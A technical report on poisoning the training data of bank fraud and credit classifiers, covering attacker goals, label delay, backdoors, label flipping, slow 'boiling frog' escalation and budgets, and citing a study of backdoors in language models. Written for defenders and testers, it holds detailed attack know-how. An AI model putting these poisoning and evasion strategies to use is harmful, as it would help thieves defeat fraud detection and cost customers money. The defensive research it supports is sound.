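# Training-Data Poisoning of Deployed Classifiers: Threat Models, Attacker Objectives and Defences in Finance

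## How a bank's classifier is trained, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. In finance the best-studied target is the fraud detector, a program that scores card payments or bank transfers so that the bank can stop the suspicious ones. Lenders and insurers run similar models on loan applications and claims.

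Such a model is a *classifier*, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "fraud" or "legitimate". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, divides a model's life into two stages. In the training stage, an algorithm receives examples with their correct classes (their *labels*) and adjusts the model to reduce its errors on them. In the deployment stage, the model classifies new cases. A bank alternates between these stages for as long as it uses the model, and much of its new training data consists of payments that the previous version let through, some of which came from criminals.

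### How many banks use such models

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises Europe's largest banks and collects figures from them every year. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reports that more than 85% of these banks use AI in some form. That share includes uses from contract review to customer support, so it is a poor guide to how many banks use fraud classifiers. The ECB's slides *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) allow a closer estimate. Ten of the banks at the workshops used AI for fraud detection, and they were about 26% of the large banks with such a system in production. This implies a total of about 38 banks, roughly a third of the 110 that reported for 2024. The same calculation gives about 15 banks for credit scoring. Neither estimate covers insurers.

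The models are mostly conventional. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks in its workshops relied mainly on models built from decision trees and used neural networks mostly for fraud detection. This evidence comes from a small sample of banks describing their own practice.

### One payment, from request to score

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy €180 of goods from an online shop. The payment request holds only a few raw fields: the merchant, card, amount, date and time. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a system modelled on their industrial partner's handles such a request. The terminal first checks the card's status, balance and spending limit. Blocking rules, simple if-then statements written by the bank's investigators, then refuse plainly fraudulent requests. The bank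 authorises whatever passes before a second set of rules and the classifier score the payment, and human investigators are the final stage.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a classifier that works in near-real time. It is often too late to stop the current payment, but it can get the card blocked before the next fraud. Other systems also run a model while the payment is being processed, when it has about a tenth of a second to respond.

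A bank can tell little from a €180 purchase unless it knows how the cardholder usually spends. It therefore computes *aggregated features* from the card's past transactions, such as average weekly spending, the number of purchases that day or the location of the last one. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, give another example, the total spent in the same country over the last 24 hours. In their tests on real card data, adding 13 aggregated features to the raw fields raised the score of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) from 0.163 to 0.219, on a scale where 1 means that every fraud ranks above every legitimate payment.

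From all these features the classifier computes a fraud score *S* between 0 and 1. The bank still has to turn the score into an action. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses two thresholds, a lower one λ_L and an upper one λ_H:

- approve the payment if *S* ≤ λ_L;
- send it to an analyst if λ_L < *S* < λ_H;
- block it if *S* ≥ λ_H.

With thresholds of, say, 0.3 and 0.9, a purchase that scores 0.2 goes straight through.

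The *decision boundary* is the surface in the space of features where the classifier's answer changes. If the classifier used only two features, the amount and the number of purchases that day, the boundary would be a line or curve on a graph, with the accepted payments on one side. Real detectors use dozens of features, so the surface can't be drawn, but the idea is the same. A fraudster cares most about the part of the boundary where automatic approval ends.

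### How a fraud comes to count as legitimate

The bank can't train its classifier on the €180 purchase until the purchase has a label. An investigator labels a few payments by phoning the cardholder. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' model, investigators check the *k* highest-scoring payments each day, along with other recent payments on the same cards. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a charge unprompted. The bank labels the remaining payments, the great majority, as genuine by default if a set number of days passes without a dispute, and then adds them to the training data.

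The stolen-card purchase had a low score, so no investigator looks at it. If the cardholder doesn't read the statement in time, the fraud goes into the training data labelled "legitimate". A later complaint can correct the label, provided the bank passes the correction on to the people who train the model. Otherwise, the mislabelled example stays in the training data until the bank discards data of that age. Even a prompt correction doesn't change the current model until the bank retrains it.

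Training only on payments that someone has checked would be safer, but there are too few of them, and they are a skewed sample because the old model picked them for looking suspicious. Waiting longer before applying the default gives cardholders more time to complain, but meanwhile the model falls behind the fraudsters.

The *label delay* is the time between a decision and the arrival of its true label. Nguyen and colleagues measured it in a working system, from the first fraud on a card to when the card was blocked. About 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days, and cardholders sometimes reported frauds weeks later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use seven days in one illustration and give a month as an example elsewhere. Given the measured delays, a bank that waited only seven days would label some frauds legitimate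 before anyone had noticed them. It would probably mislabel more than these delays suggest, because the measurements can include only cards whose fraud somebody eventually found.

Scores alone can't replace the missing labels. Deng proves that, without some assumption about the labels still to come, the same records could mean that every recent automatic approval was sound or that every one was a fraud.

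The problem is harder for lenders, because a default may show up only months after the loan decision, and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay or default. The lender therefore rarely learns that it refused a good borrower. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this second gap "endogenous censoring", meaning that the model's own rejections determine which labels will never exist.

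### Retraining

A bank's *update policy* is how often it retrains and on which data. The card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe retrains once a day, in the evening, when enough of the investigators' answers have come in. If labels are delayed by δ days, then at the end of day *t* the bank has labels for all payments up to day *t* − δ. For later days, it has labels only for the payments that investigators have checked.

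European practice looks more cautious. None of the 13 banks that Singh and colleagues describe allows a model to keep learning by itself after deployment. Poisoning is still possible, because a bank can train a new version on recent data that includes mislabelled payments, then test and release it. But the ban gives a person the chance to inspect the data before it reaches the model. Anyone writing a threat model needs to know the retraining interval, which the ECB's published findings don't give.

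Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, describe financial AI in general as a loop in which a model's outputs later become its inputs. The loop is short for a fraud detector, because approving a payment is the first step towards labelling it legitimate.

### Rare frauds and two kinds of error

A *false negative* is a fraud that the classifier passes, and a *false positive* is a legitimate payment that it flags. Both cost money, and balancing them is difficult because frauds are rare, generally below 1% of transactions according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). Such a large difference between the numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions is called *class imbalance*.

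If 500 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is right 99.5% of the time but catches no fraud. A much better model might catch 400 of the frauds and wrongly flag 1% of the legitimate payments. That 1% is 995 payments, so fewer than three in ten of its alerts would be for actual fraud. Investigators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts, which pushes banks to set their thresholds high and let doubtful payments through.

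Imbalance also makes a poisoning attack easier to overlook. If 25 of the 500 frauds end up labelled legitimate, they are only 0.025% of the data but 5% of the fraud examples the model could have learned from.

### Poisoning and evasion

*Evasion* means shaping an input so that an already trained classifier gets it wrong, without changing the model. Poisoning changes the model by interfering with its training. Vassilev and colleagues separate the two by stage, and the distinction is clear enough for an image classifier trained once on a fixed collection of pictures.

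Paladini, Monti and colleagues point out in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* that a single fraudulent bank transfer can be both evasion and poisoning. The attacker designs the transfer to get past the detector, which is evasion. If it succeeds, the bank adds it to the training data with the wrong label, and the next model learns from it, which is poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the bank's records and has no *label influence*, meaning no power to set the recorded class.

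In the example, a €180 purchase at an unfamiliar shop is marked legitimate, and the next version of the model trains on it. One such row will rarely make a measurable difference, but several, on cards with similar histories, may move the boundary far enough for a €250 purchase to pass where it would have failed before. The attacker simulated by Paladini and colleagues works in a similar way, stealing larger sums as the bank retrains. The order of events helps the defender, because an attacker using this route must evade the classifier before poisoning it.

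The authorised purchase also joins the card's history, from which the bank computes its aggregated features. This raises the card's average spending, so the next large purchase looks a little less unusual even before the model is retrained. Because the model hasn't changed, this is not data poisoning. Anyone testing a poisoning attack has to measure this effect separately from the effect of retraining, or they will attribute to retraining a change that the card's longer history caused.

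Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) concentrate on evasion in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* because they doubt that fraudsters can poison a bank's model in practice. They argue that outsiders generally can't access the training set, and that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to matter, given how many a bank processes every day. The first argument applies to tampering with stored records, but much less to fraudulent transactions that the bank records itself. The second is a serious objection to any attack on the model as a whole. It has less force against an attacker who wants to change the model's output for only a few customers, such as the thirty victims in the simulations by Paladini and colleagues.

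### Poor data and drift

A classifier can get worse without anyone attacking it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore exclude ordinary design and implementation flaws from their taxonomy. A threat model should exclude them too, although they can cause some of the same symptoms as an attack.

Poor data contains unintentional errors, such as the wrong country recorded by a feed, payments entered twice, or known frauds still marked legitimate because of a backlog of complaints. Such errors are a realistic worry, since only a few of the banks at the ECB workshops reported that they effectively apply data management standards and adapt them to AI models.

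*Drift* is change in the world that the data describe. Customers travel, move house or start shopping online, and a model trained on last year's habits misjudges this year's payments, even if the old labels are all correct. Because of drift, a bank can't protect itself from poisoning by giving up retraining. Lunghi and colleagues note that the system has to adapt continually as habits change. Fraudsters change their methods too, and researchers usually count this as drift. A new scam that fools the detector is hostile, but it is poisoning only if the fraudsters also mean to influence what the next model learns.

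Intent is thus part of the definition, but an investigator can't tell intent from a single row of data. A thief who gets away with one purchase and never thinks about machine learning leaves the same mislabelled example as a poisoner, and it does the same damage to the model. The investigator has to look for patterns across many payments. If the frauds later found among the "legitimate" examples keep leading to the same recipients, and the amounts rise after each retraining, an accident is unlikely. If the errors begin on the day a data feed changed and benefit nobody in particular, poor data is the more likely cause. If a fresh check finds that the labels were right all along, the problem is probably drift.

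## Stating what the attacker wants

If intent separates poisoning from accidental data errors, a threat model has to state what the attacker intends. In *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud*, the law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the US Treasury's definition of poisoning, which allows for two aims, to "impair the training process or gain a desired output of a model". A saboteur with the first aim wants widespread errors, while a thief who needs one transfer to go through would prefer the detector to work normally for everyone else.

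### The dimensions of a goal

Most classifications of attackers' goals descend from the one in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), whose running example is a program that watches a computer network for intrusions. The paper classifies attacks in three ways. The first is whether the attack alters the training or only probes the finished model. Poisoning always alters the training. The second is whether the attacker is after particular cases (a *targeted* attack) or any case at all (an *indiscriminate* one), which the paper treats as a matter of degree. The third is which security property the attack violates. An *integrity* violation lets hostile cases through as normal. An *availability* violation causes so many errors, both misses and false alarms, that the system becomes unusable.

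Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper that shares the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* with the NIST taxonomy, added *privacy* violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) then added *error specificity*, which is whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. According to a footnote in *Wild Patterns* (2017), some earlier work had used "targeted" to mean that the attacker wants a specific error, rather than errors on specific cases. Anyone comparing threat models should therefore check which sense each team means. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, avoids the confusion by using the terms "sample-specific" and "error-specific".

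Paladini and colleagues consider error specificity (whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label or any wrong label) relevant only when there are more than two classes, because with two, a fraud can only be misclassified as legitimate. A threat model should still state the direction of the error, since missed frauds and false alarms hurt different people. It should also state the outcome the attacker wants. A thief needs transactions to be approved automatically, while someone who wants to waste analysts' time only needs them to be sent for review.

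Vassilev and colleagues keep integrity, availability and privacy as the main goals in the 2025 NIST taxonomy. For poisoning, however, they distinguish availability from integrity by which cases are affected. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all cases, while targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity on a few. They also describe *subpopulation* poisoning, which affects every case that shares certain features, such as all transfers from newly opened accounts. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in much the same way.

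The shorthand loses two combinations that Barreno and colleagues had in their original table, and a bank has reason to worry about both. One is an attack that makes the system unusable for a single person or service. The other lets through any fraud at all, whoever the victim is. It's safer to state the error and the cases separately:

| | Chosen cases | Any case |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds pass as legitimate | Transfers from thirty particular accounts go through | The detector misses frauds in general |
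| Honest payments look fraudulent | One shop's customers can't pay | False alarms swamp the analysts |

Most threat models for poisoning can leave out privacy. Vassilev and colleagues list several privacy attacks on predictive models, but none is a form of data poisoning.

### Getting chosen frauds accepted

A targeted attack is the obvious choice for a thief, and it is the kind that Paladini and colleagues simulate. The attacker can already use certain customers' accounts and wants the bank to accept transfers from them. The attack counts as targeted even if the victims are simply whoever fell for a phishing email. In lending, the attack benefits an applicant whom the lender would otherwise refuse. Zeng and colleagues add money launderers, who need a monitoring system to miss their transfers.

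The frauds that a poisoned detector accepts look ordinary in the features the attacker controls. In the attack by Paladini and colleagues, the attacker fits the amount and time to the victim's habits. The recipient's account and the internet connection are harder to imitate, so an investigator may find values there that are new for the victim. The detector's overall accuracy hardly changes. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of anomaly detectors that keep learning while in use, includes this stealth in the attacker's goal, which is to make the detector miss the chosen attack without raising false alerts on clean data.

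Paladini and colleagues define a set of metrics for such attacks, and an invented example shows how they work. A thief controls ten accounts for four weeks and submits 30 transfers. The bank accepts 24 and stops six, each on a different account, on days 3, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 23, and it freezes those six accounts. The thief takes €2,000 in the first week, then €3,000, €4,500 and €5,400 in the following three weeks. The bank's data contain 100,000 transactions.

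| Metric | Formula | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate | accepted frauds / submitted frauds | 24 / 30 = 80% |
| Detection rate | protected victims / all victims | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Detection time | median number of days from the start of the attack to each detected fraud | 10 days |
| Money stolen | sum of the amounts of all accepted frauds | €14,900 |
| Weekly increase | average of (M(w+1) − M(w)) / M(w), where M(w) is the money stolen in week w | 40% |
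| Poisoning rate | accepted frauds / all transactions | 0.024% |

The evasion rate is the share of fraudulent payments that go through, while the detection rate is the share of victims for whom the bank stops at least one fraud. Both can be high at once, because a victim counts as protected even if nine frauds went through before the bank stopped one. A detection rate of 60% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the customers' money is safe. The poisoning rate measures how much of the training data is contaminated, not how much the attacker gains from it.

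### Raising the amount over time

A thief who gets €600 through this month may care more about whether €900 will pass next month, after the classifier is retrained. The attacker simulated by Paladini and colleagues increases both the number and the value of transfers, so an investigator would expect both to rise on the same accounts after each retraining.

A threat model should measure a thief's success by both the amount stolen and the percentage increase from the previous week. A rise from €100 to €300 is a 200% increase, while a rise from €10,000 to €15,000 is only 50% but costs the bank's customers far more. The percentage is also undefined if the thief stole nothing the week before.

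Even a steep rise doesn't prove that poisoning worked, because the thief may just be getting bolder against a detector that was always too lenient. A tester can check by running the same attack against a copy of the model that never trains on the accepted frauds, and attributing only the difference between the two runs to poisoning.

### Delaying detection

The attacker may want to postpone two discoveries: that a payment was fraudulent, and that the model has gone wrong.

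Delaying detection lets the thief make more payments before the bank freezes the account. In the card system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, about 70% of compromised cards had at least three further payments within a day of the first fraud, and the bank had not yet blocked most of the cards by then. Some of those payments were presumably the cardholder's own, but many followed the first fraud almost immediately, which fits the experts' view that thieves use a card repeatedly until it is blocked. If the card used for the €180 purchase stays open for three more purchases of that size, the thief gains another €540.

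Delay also lets the wrong label into more versions of the model. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* reports that a chargeback request, in which the cardholder asks for the money back, usually takes nearly a month to arrive. If a bank labels undisputed payments as legitimate after seven days and the cardholder complains on day 30, a bank that retrains weekly will have trained three or four versions on the wrong label by then, and one that retrains daily will have trained about 23. A bank that retrains quarterly may well correct the label before training any model on it.

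*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that validation and quality checks at regulated institutions then delay the corrected model. It calls the wait for labels a "blind period" because the bank has no reliable evidence during this time of how well its model is doing. An attacker who lengthens this period hides both the theft and the damage to the model.

That damage can stay small for a long time. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2024), who added a few malicious examples at each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds and 0.73% after ten, so someone checking at round ten would have found little to worry about, but it reached 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial and had only two features, so a real fraud detector may not fail so abruptly.

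Time can also make the poisoning itself cheaper. Barreno and colleagues analysed a toy detector that accepts everything inside a sphere centred on the average of its training data, and retrains only on what it has accepted. An attacker wants to drag the sphere over a point that lies outside it. To move the sphere by D times its radius in T retrainings, the attacker needs at least

M = ((T − 1) / (T − D))^(T − 1)

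poisoned points. For a move of three radii, that means 27 points in four retrainings, 16 in five, or about 10 in ten. However many retrainings there are, the bound never falls below about 7.4. The toy model gives the attacker control of all the training data, so a real attack would need many more points. The useful result is the exchange rate between points and rounds, which favours a patient attacker.

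Detection time is the usual measure of delay, but it covers only the frauds the bank eventually detects. In the invented case, the median of ten days leaves out the four customers whose accounts the bank never froze. A simple measure of the delay in noticing a damaged model would be the number of times the bank retrains it before removing the wrong labels.

### Patience against quick theft

Large payments attract attention, so an attacker who wants to go undetected for longer usually has to steal less at first. Paladini and colleagues simulated an attacker with three strategies. In the greedy strategy, the attacker makes a few high-value transfers. In the conservative strategy, the attacker raises the amounts slowly, and the medium strategy falls in between. They capped the rise in a transfer's value at €5,000 for the greedy strategy and €2,500 for the conservative one.

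*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) expresses the same compromise as a formula for what the attacker tries to maximise:

W′ = W − φΛ

Here W is the harm done by a poisoned example, Λ is a penalty for how easily a filter would spot it, and φ is the weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. Concealment matters because poison is useless to the attacker if the defender finds and removes it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also treat damage and concealment as competing objectives, and argue that an attacker may do better with many slightly altered examples than with a few extreme ones. Their experiments used models that predict a number rather than a class.

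Huang and colleagues report a trade-off between speed and stealth in attacks on a detector of abnormal network traffic. Their simulated attacker added misleading traffic and increased it by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week, a method they call "boiling frog" poisoning. The two faster schedules made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do as much harm but were harder to notice.

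The more profitable rate of theft depends on how long the thief's access will last. Suppose a thief can steal either €200 a day with a 5% daily chance of detection, or €1,000 a day with a 40% chance, and loses the account when the bank detects a fraud. With unlimited time, the expected total is €3,800 for the careful strategy and €1,500 for the greedy one. If access will expire after three days, the expected totals are about €540 and €1,180. A threat model therefore needs a time horizon. Patience isn't a safe default assumption either, since greedy strategies usually earned more in the simulations by Paladini and colleagues.

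### Degrading the detector for everyone

General degradation of the classifier is an odd goal for an ordinary thief, who would do all the work of poisoning it and share the benefit with every other criminal using the bank. It makes more sense for an extortionist, a saboteur, or a gang that commits so many frauds that it doesn't mind which ones go undetected. Barreno and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also try to cause enough errors that the administrators switch the detector off.

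Availability poisoning is also the easiest kind to notice. Vassilev and colleagues say that it usually shows up in standard performance figures. A suitable measure is the fall in *recall*, the share of frauds that the model catches, at a fixed false-positive rate. The test cases need labels that the attacker couldn't influence. Otherwise the bank may be testing the model against the same wrong labels it was trained on.

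An attacker may need more poisoned examples to degrade a classifier generally than to force chosen errors. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment on a small artificial set of online orders, in which general degradation took 100 poisoned examples and forcing chosen errors took 12 or 21, depending on the model. The article calls the narrow attack a "backdoor", but its definition of the term doesn't require a trigger. In NIST's terms, a narrow attack without a trigger is targeted poisoning.

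### Flooding analysts and blocking honest customers

MITRE D3FEND's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, describes attackers who send a system junk data to set off detections and waste analysts' time. This is poisoning only if the attacker intends the bank to train its next model on the junk, so that the new model raises alarms about honest customers.

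Huang and colleagues showed how an attacker can poison an email filter called SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam full of everyday words. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but it also learns to associate the words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. The researchers suggest that a spammer might benefit if the annoyed user turns the filter off, and a dishonest business owner might benefit if a competitor's orders never arrive. For the second purpose, they tested a narrower attack that uses words the attacker expects to appear in one particular message.

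In a bank, the equivalent would be fraudulent payments that closely resemble those of some honest group, or honest payments recorded as fraud. The second can happen without an attacker, because customers sometimes request chargebacks for reasons other than fraud. In either case, examples labelled "fraud" would be concentrated in one merchant, region or type of customer, and most later alerts there would be false. Zeng and colleagues describe a lending version, in which a poisoned model refuses creditworthy borrowers. A rival lender could take those customers, and the first lender might never find out.

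The false-positive rate measures the attacker's success at this goal, but the bank should calculate it for the affected group as well as overall. One shop's customers could lose the use of their cards without much change in the overall rate.

Flooding matters when alerts outnumber what the analysts can check. The detector in the earlier example raised 1,395 alerts, 995 of them false. If the false alarms double, the total rises to 2,390. A team that can check 1,500 leaves 890 unexamined. Some of those will be real frauds, so a thief might want to cause a flood to make a theft more likely to go unchecked.

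### Planting a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a learned association that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. In a payments model, the trigger might be an unusual amount combined with a particular merchant category. The attacker has to influence the training data and put the trigger into later payments. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control of both.

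The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a backdoor can go unused for months. That would suit an insider, or a supplier who trains the model for the bank, better than a card thief who needs money quickly. The backdoor may not affect the bank's performance figures, but the training data may contain a group of examples that share a rare combination of features and all carry the same label.

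The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of cases with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer. It should be compared with the rate for the same cases without the trigger. If 95 of 100 frauds pass the bank's detector with the trigger and 90 pass without it, the detector is weak and the trigger adds little. Most of the research concerns images, so published success rates may not apply to payment records.

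### Writing the objective down

A reviewer should reject this statement:

> Attackers may poison the training data in order to reduce the model's accuracy and commit fraud.

The statement combines two goals that often conflict, since a thief has good reason to avoid changing the model's overall accuracy. It doesn't specify whose payments are at risk or for how long, and no test result could be evidence against it.

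A reviewer could accept the following statement. Its figures are illustrative, and each bank would set its own according to the losses it can bear.

> A criminal group has access to the online accounts of about 30 retail customers. It wants the detector to approve, without review, transfers from those accounts to recipients the group controls. This is a targeted integrity violation, in which frauds pass as legitimate. The group expects to keep access for eight weeks, during which the bank retrains the detector four times, and it will accept smaller transfers at first to steal more later. It wants results for other customers to stay the same so nobody investigates the detector. The group achieves its objective if, in simulation, it steals more than €50,000 in total and at least 20% more than it would from a model that never trains on the accepted frauds. The bank will also report the evasion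 rate, detection rate, detection time, weekly increase and poisoning rate.

The €50,000 threshold determines whether the theft is large enough to matter, and the 20% threshold determines whether poisoning contributed to it. If the group can steal €80,000 whether or not the training data is poisoned, the bank has a serious fraud problem, but it needs a better detector rather than cleaner training data. A bank that is also worried about sabotage, flooding or a backdoor needs a separate statement of the attacker's goal for each, because a detector that passes this test could still be vulnerable to them.

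## Setting the attacker's access, knowledge and budget

The criminal group in that statement has thirty accounts and eight weeks. A tester still needs to decide which records the group can alter, what it knows about the detector and how many poisoned examples it can add. Overestimating the group's capabilities will make the bank pay to defend itself against an attacker who doesn't exist, while underestimating them will let a weak detector pass the test.

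### Who can write to the training data

An easy way to find the possible attackers is to ask who supplied each value in one row of the training data.

| Who | What they can add or change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Their own payments, applications and claims | The bank knows who they are |
| Fraudsters using stolen accounts | Payments in the victim's name | The bank freezes the account once it detects a fraud |
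| Merchants | Payments at their own terminals, and so the terminals' history | They have no influence on payments elsewhere |
| Insiders | Whatever stored records their job lets them edit | Access logs and second checks |
| Data vendors | The fields they supply, on every row that uses them | They can't create payments |
| Partner banks | Their own contribution, if several banks train a model together | The other banks' data |

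A vendor that also trains the model could tamper with its code or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues treat control of the model and of the source code as capabilities separate from control of the training data, so such a vendor needs a separate threat model.

### Who sets the labels

Someone who can add a row usually can't choose its label, so the threat model should record the two powers separately.

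A dishonest analyst can mislabel cases directly, but normally only those in their own queue. Customers have a little influence over the labels on their own payments, because they can make a genuine purchase and then report it as fraud.

A thief can't change the rule that undisputed payments count as legitimate, but can choose which customers to defraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) observes that some customers rarely check their card statements. Fraud against those customers is more likely to be mislabelled as legitimate.

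Outside feeds, such as police lists of known fraudsters, can also supply labels, but they tend to lag behind the crimes. In a payment-fraud case described in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), some accounts were missing from the police list only because enforcement was slow. A bank that treated everyone missing from such a list as honest would mislabel many fraudsters, even if no attacker had tampered with the feed.

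### What label influence makes possible

An attacker who controls labels can use *label flipping*, giving training examples the wrong class. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) measured the effect of the label alone. Alparslan chose rows from 30 public datasets that a model classified correctly, added one exact copy of a chosen row to the training data with the wrong label, and retrained the model. The copy reversed the prediction for 98.7% of the chosen rows in a random forest, 52% in CatBoost (another model built from decision trees) and 1.8% in logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Adding the same copy with its correct label reversed no predictions.

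The training sets had at most 2,400 rows. An exact copy is the most favourable example an attacker could have, but a card thief could hardly make one, because each new payment changes the card's aggregated features. An insider could relabel existing cases without creating new examples.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, changed 2% of the labels in a set of small images and left the images untouched. The trained model then gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.4% of test images with the trigger, although no training image contained it. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 of 50,000 labels changed and reached 99.7%.

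A bank insider would probably do worse than the simulated attacker behind those percentages, who could train models on all the pictures and then pick the most useful labels to change anywhere in the collection. An analyst sees only part of the data and would also need an accomplice to make payments containing the trigger. Still, a threat model shouldn't rule out a backdoor just because an insider can't edit payments.

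An attacker who can't influence labels is limited to *clean-label poisoning*, in which the attacker changes features and someone else assigns the labels. This usually takes more examples than an attack that also changes labels. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), a backdoor in one neural network took 37 rows when the attacker could change their labels and 121 otherwise. On loan data, the attack without label control needed twice the poisoning rate.

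The term "clean-label" can mislead in fraud detection because it is used in two senses. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, describes clean-label examples as consistent with their labels, so they survive an inspection for wrong labels. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the attacker can't determine the labels. A fraudulent transfer accepted as legitimate fits only the second description, because its label is false but the thief didn't choose it. A threat model should therefore state both who sets the label and whether it will be true. Rechecking labels can expose a thief's accepted transfers but not poisoned rows whose labels are correct.

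### What the attacker knows

Paladini and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge as a tuple of six items, (F, A, w, D, U, P). They use it to define a *white-box* attacker, who knows everything, a *gray-box* attacker, who knows part, and a *black-box* attacker, who knows nothing about the detector itself.

| Item | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | Nearest part of FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
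| F: the features | Known | Known | Unknown | Features |
| A: the learning algorithm | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Algorithms |
| w: its parameters and settings | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Algorithms |
| D: the training data | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Instances |
| U: the victims' past transactions | Known | Partly known | Partly known | Features (their exact values) |
| P: the update policy | Known | Known | Unknown | None |

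The last column refers to the FAIL model, which Suciu and colleagues proposed as a general description of attackers. The letters stand for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. The first three cover what the attacker knows. *Leverage* is the set of features the attacker can modify. It is not in the six-item tuple because Paladini and colleagues describe the attacker's powers separately.

FAIL has no entry for the retraining schedule, which would help a patient attacker, and neither scheme has an entry for influence over labels. To cover both, a bank can use the six items to describe the attacker's knowledge, FAIL's leverage to describe control over features, and a separate entry for labels.

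Listing the attacker's access, knowledge and budget is safer than relying on the term "black-box", which papers use differently. Suciu and colleagues found that the black-box attacker in one earlier paper knew every feature of the target model, while the attacker in another saw only the raw data. The black-box attacker in the bank study has considerable resources: some of the victims' past transactions, and a set of real bank transfers on which to train a *surrogate model*, the attacker's own approximation of the detector. Paladini and colleagues admit that such a dataset is hard to get, because banks don't publish their data.

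Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, a study of evasion in card fraud, doubt that most fraudsters could see the victims' history either. In the attacks they review, the fraudster reads this history through malware on the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card. They cite earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card. The attacker they model may know how the bank computes its features, but not their values for a particular card.

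The two assumptions suit different crimes. It is reasonable to assume partial knowledge of U when the attacker has taken over an online bank account, because they can usually read its past payments, but someone with a stolen card number usually can't see the cardholder's past payments.

How much else to grant the attacker is a matter of judgement. Security engineers generally assume that an attacker will learn any secret, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Lunghi and colleagues make an exception for the trained model's parameters, because these change over time and few criminals could obtain them often enough to matter. A sensible compromise is to use the gray-box attacker for the main test and the white-box attacker to estimate the worst case. An insider may start out close to the white-box attacker on some items.

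### Measuring the budget

The *poisoning budget* is the number or share of training examples that the attacker can insert or alter. If an attacker adds m rows to n clean ones, the number is m and the share is m / (n + m). The monetary budget is what those m rows cost the attacker.

For a targeted attack or a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples is usually a better measure than their share of the training data. The attacker has to outweigh only the honest examples that resemble the chosen cases, so extra data about unrelated customers makes little difference. The thief with 24 accepted frauds had poisoned 0.024% of 100,000 transactions. At a bank with a million transactions, the same 24 frauds would be only 0.0024%, but they might have much the same effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about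 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Fraud detectors may behave differently, so a tester should run the same attack at two or more training-set sizes and see whether the required number stays the same.

When the attacker wants to degrade the whole classifier, the poisoned share of the training data is more informative than the number of poisoned rows, because the poison's effect depends on how much honest data there is. Vassilev and colleagues note that label flipping may require a large percentage of the examples to degrade a classifier in this way. For an attack on a group of customers, the useful figure is the poisoned share of that group's examples, since the number of poisoned rows needed grows with the size of the group.

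Any poisoning rate needs a stated denominator. In the experiment that took 37 or 121 poisoned rows, the corresponding rates were 0.01% of all the data and nearly 2% of one class. The row counts differ roughly threefold, but the rates differ about 200-fold because they have different denominators.

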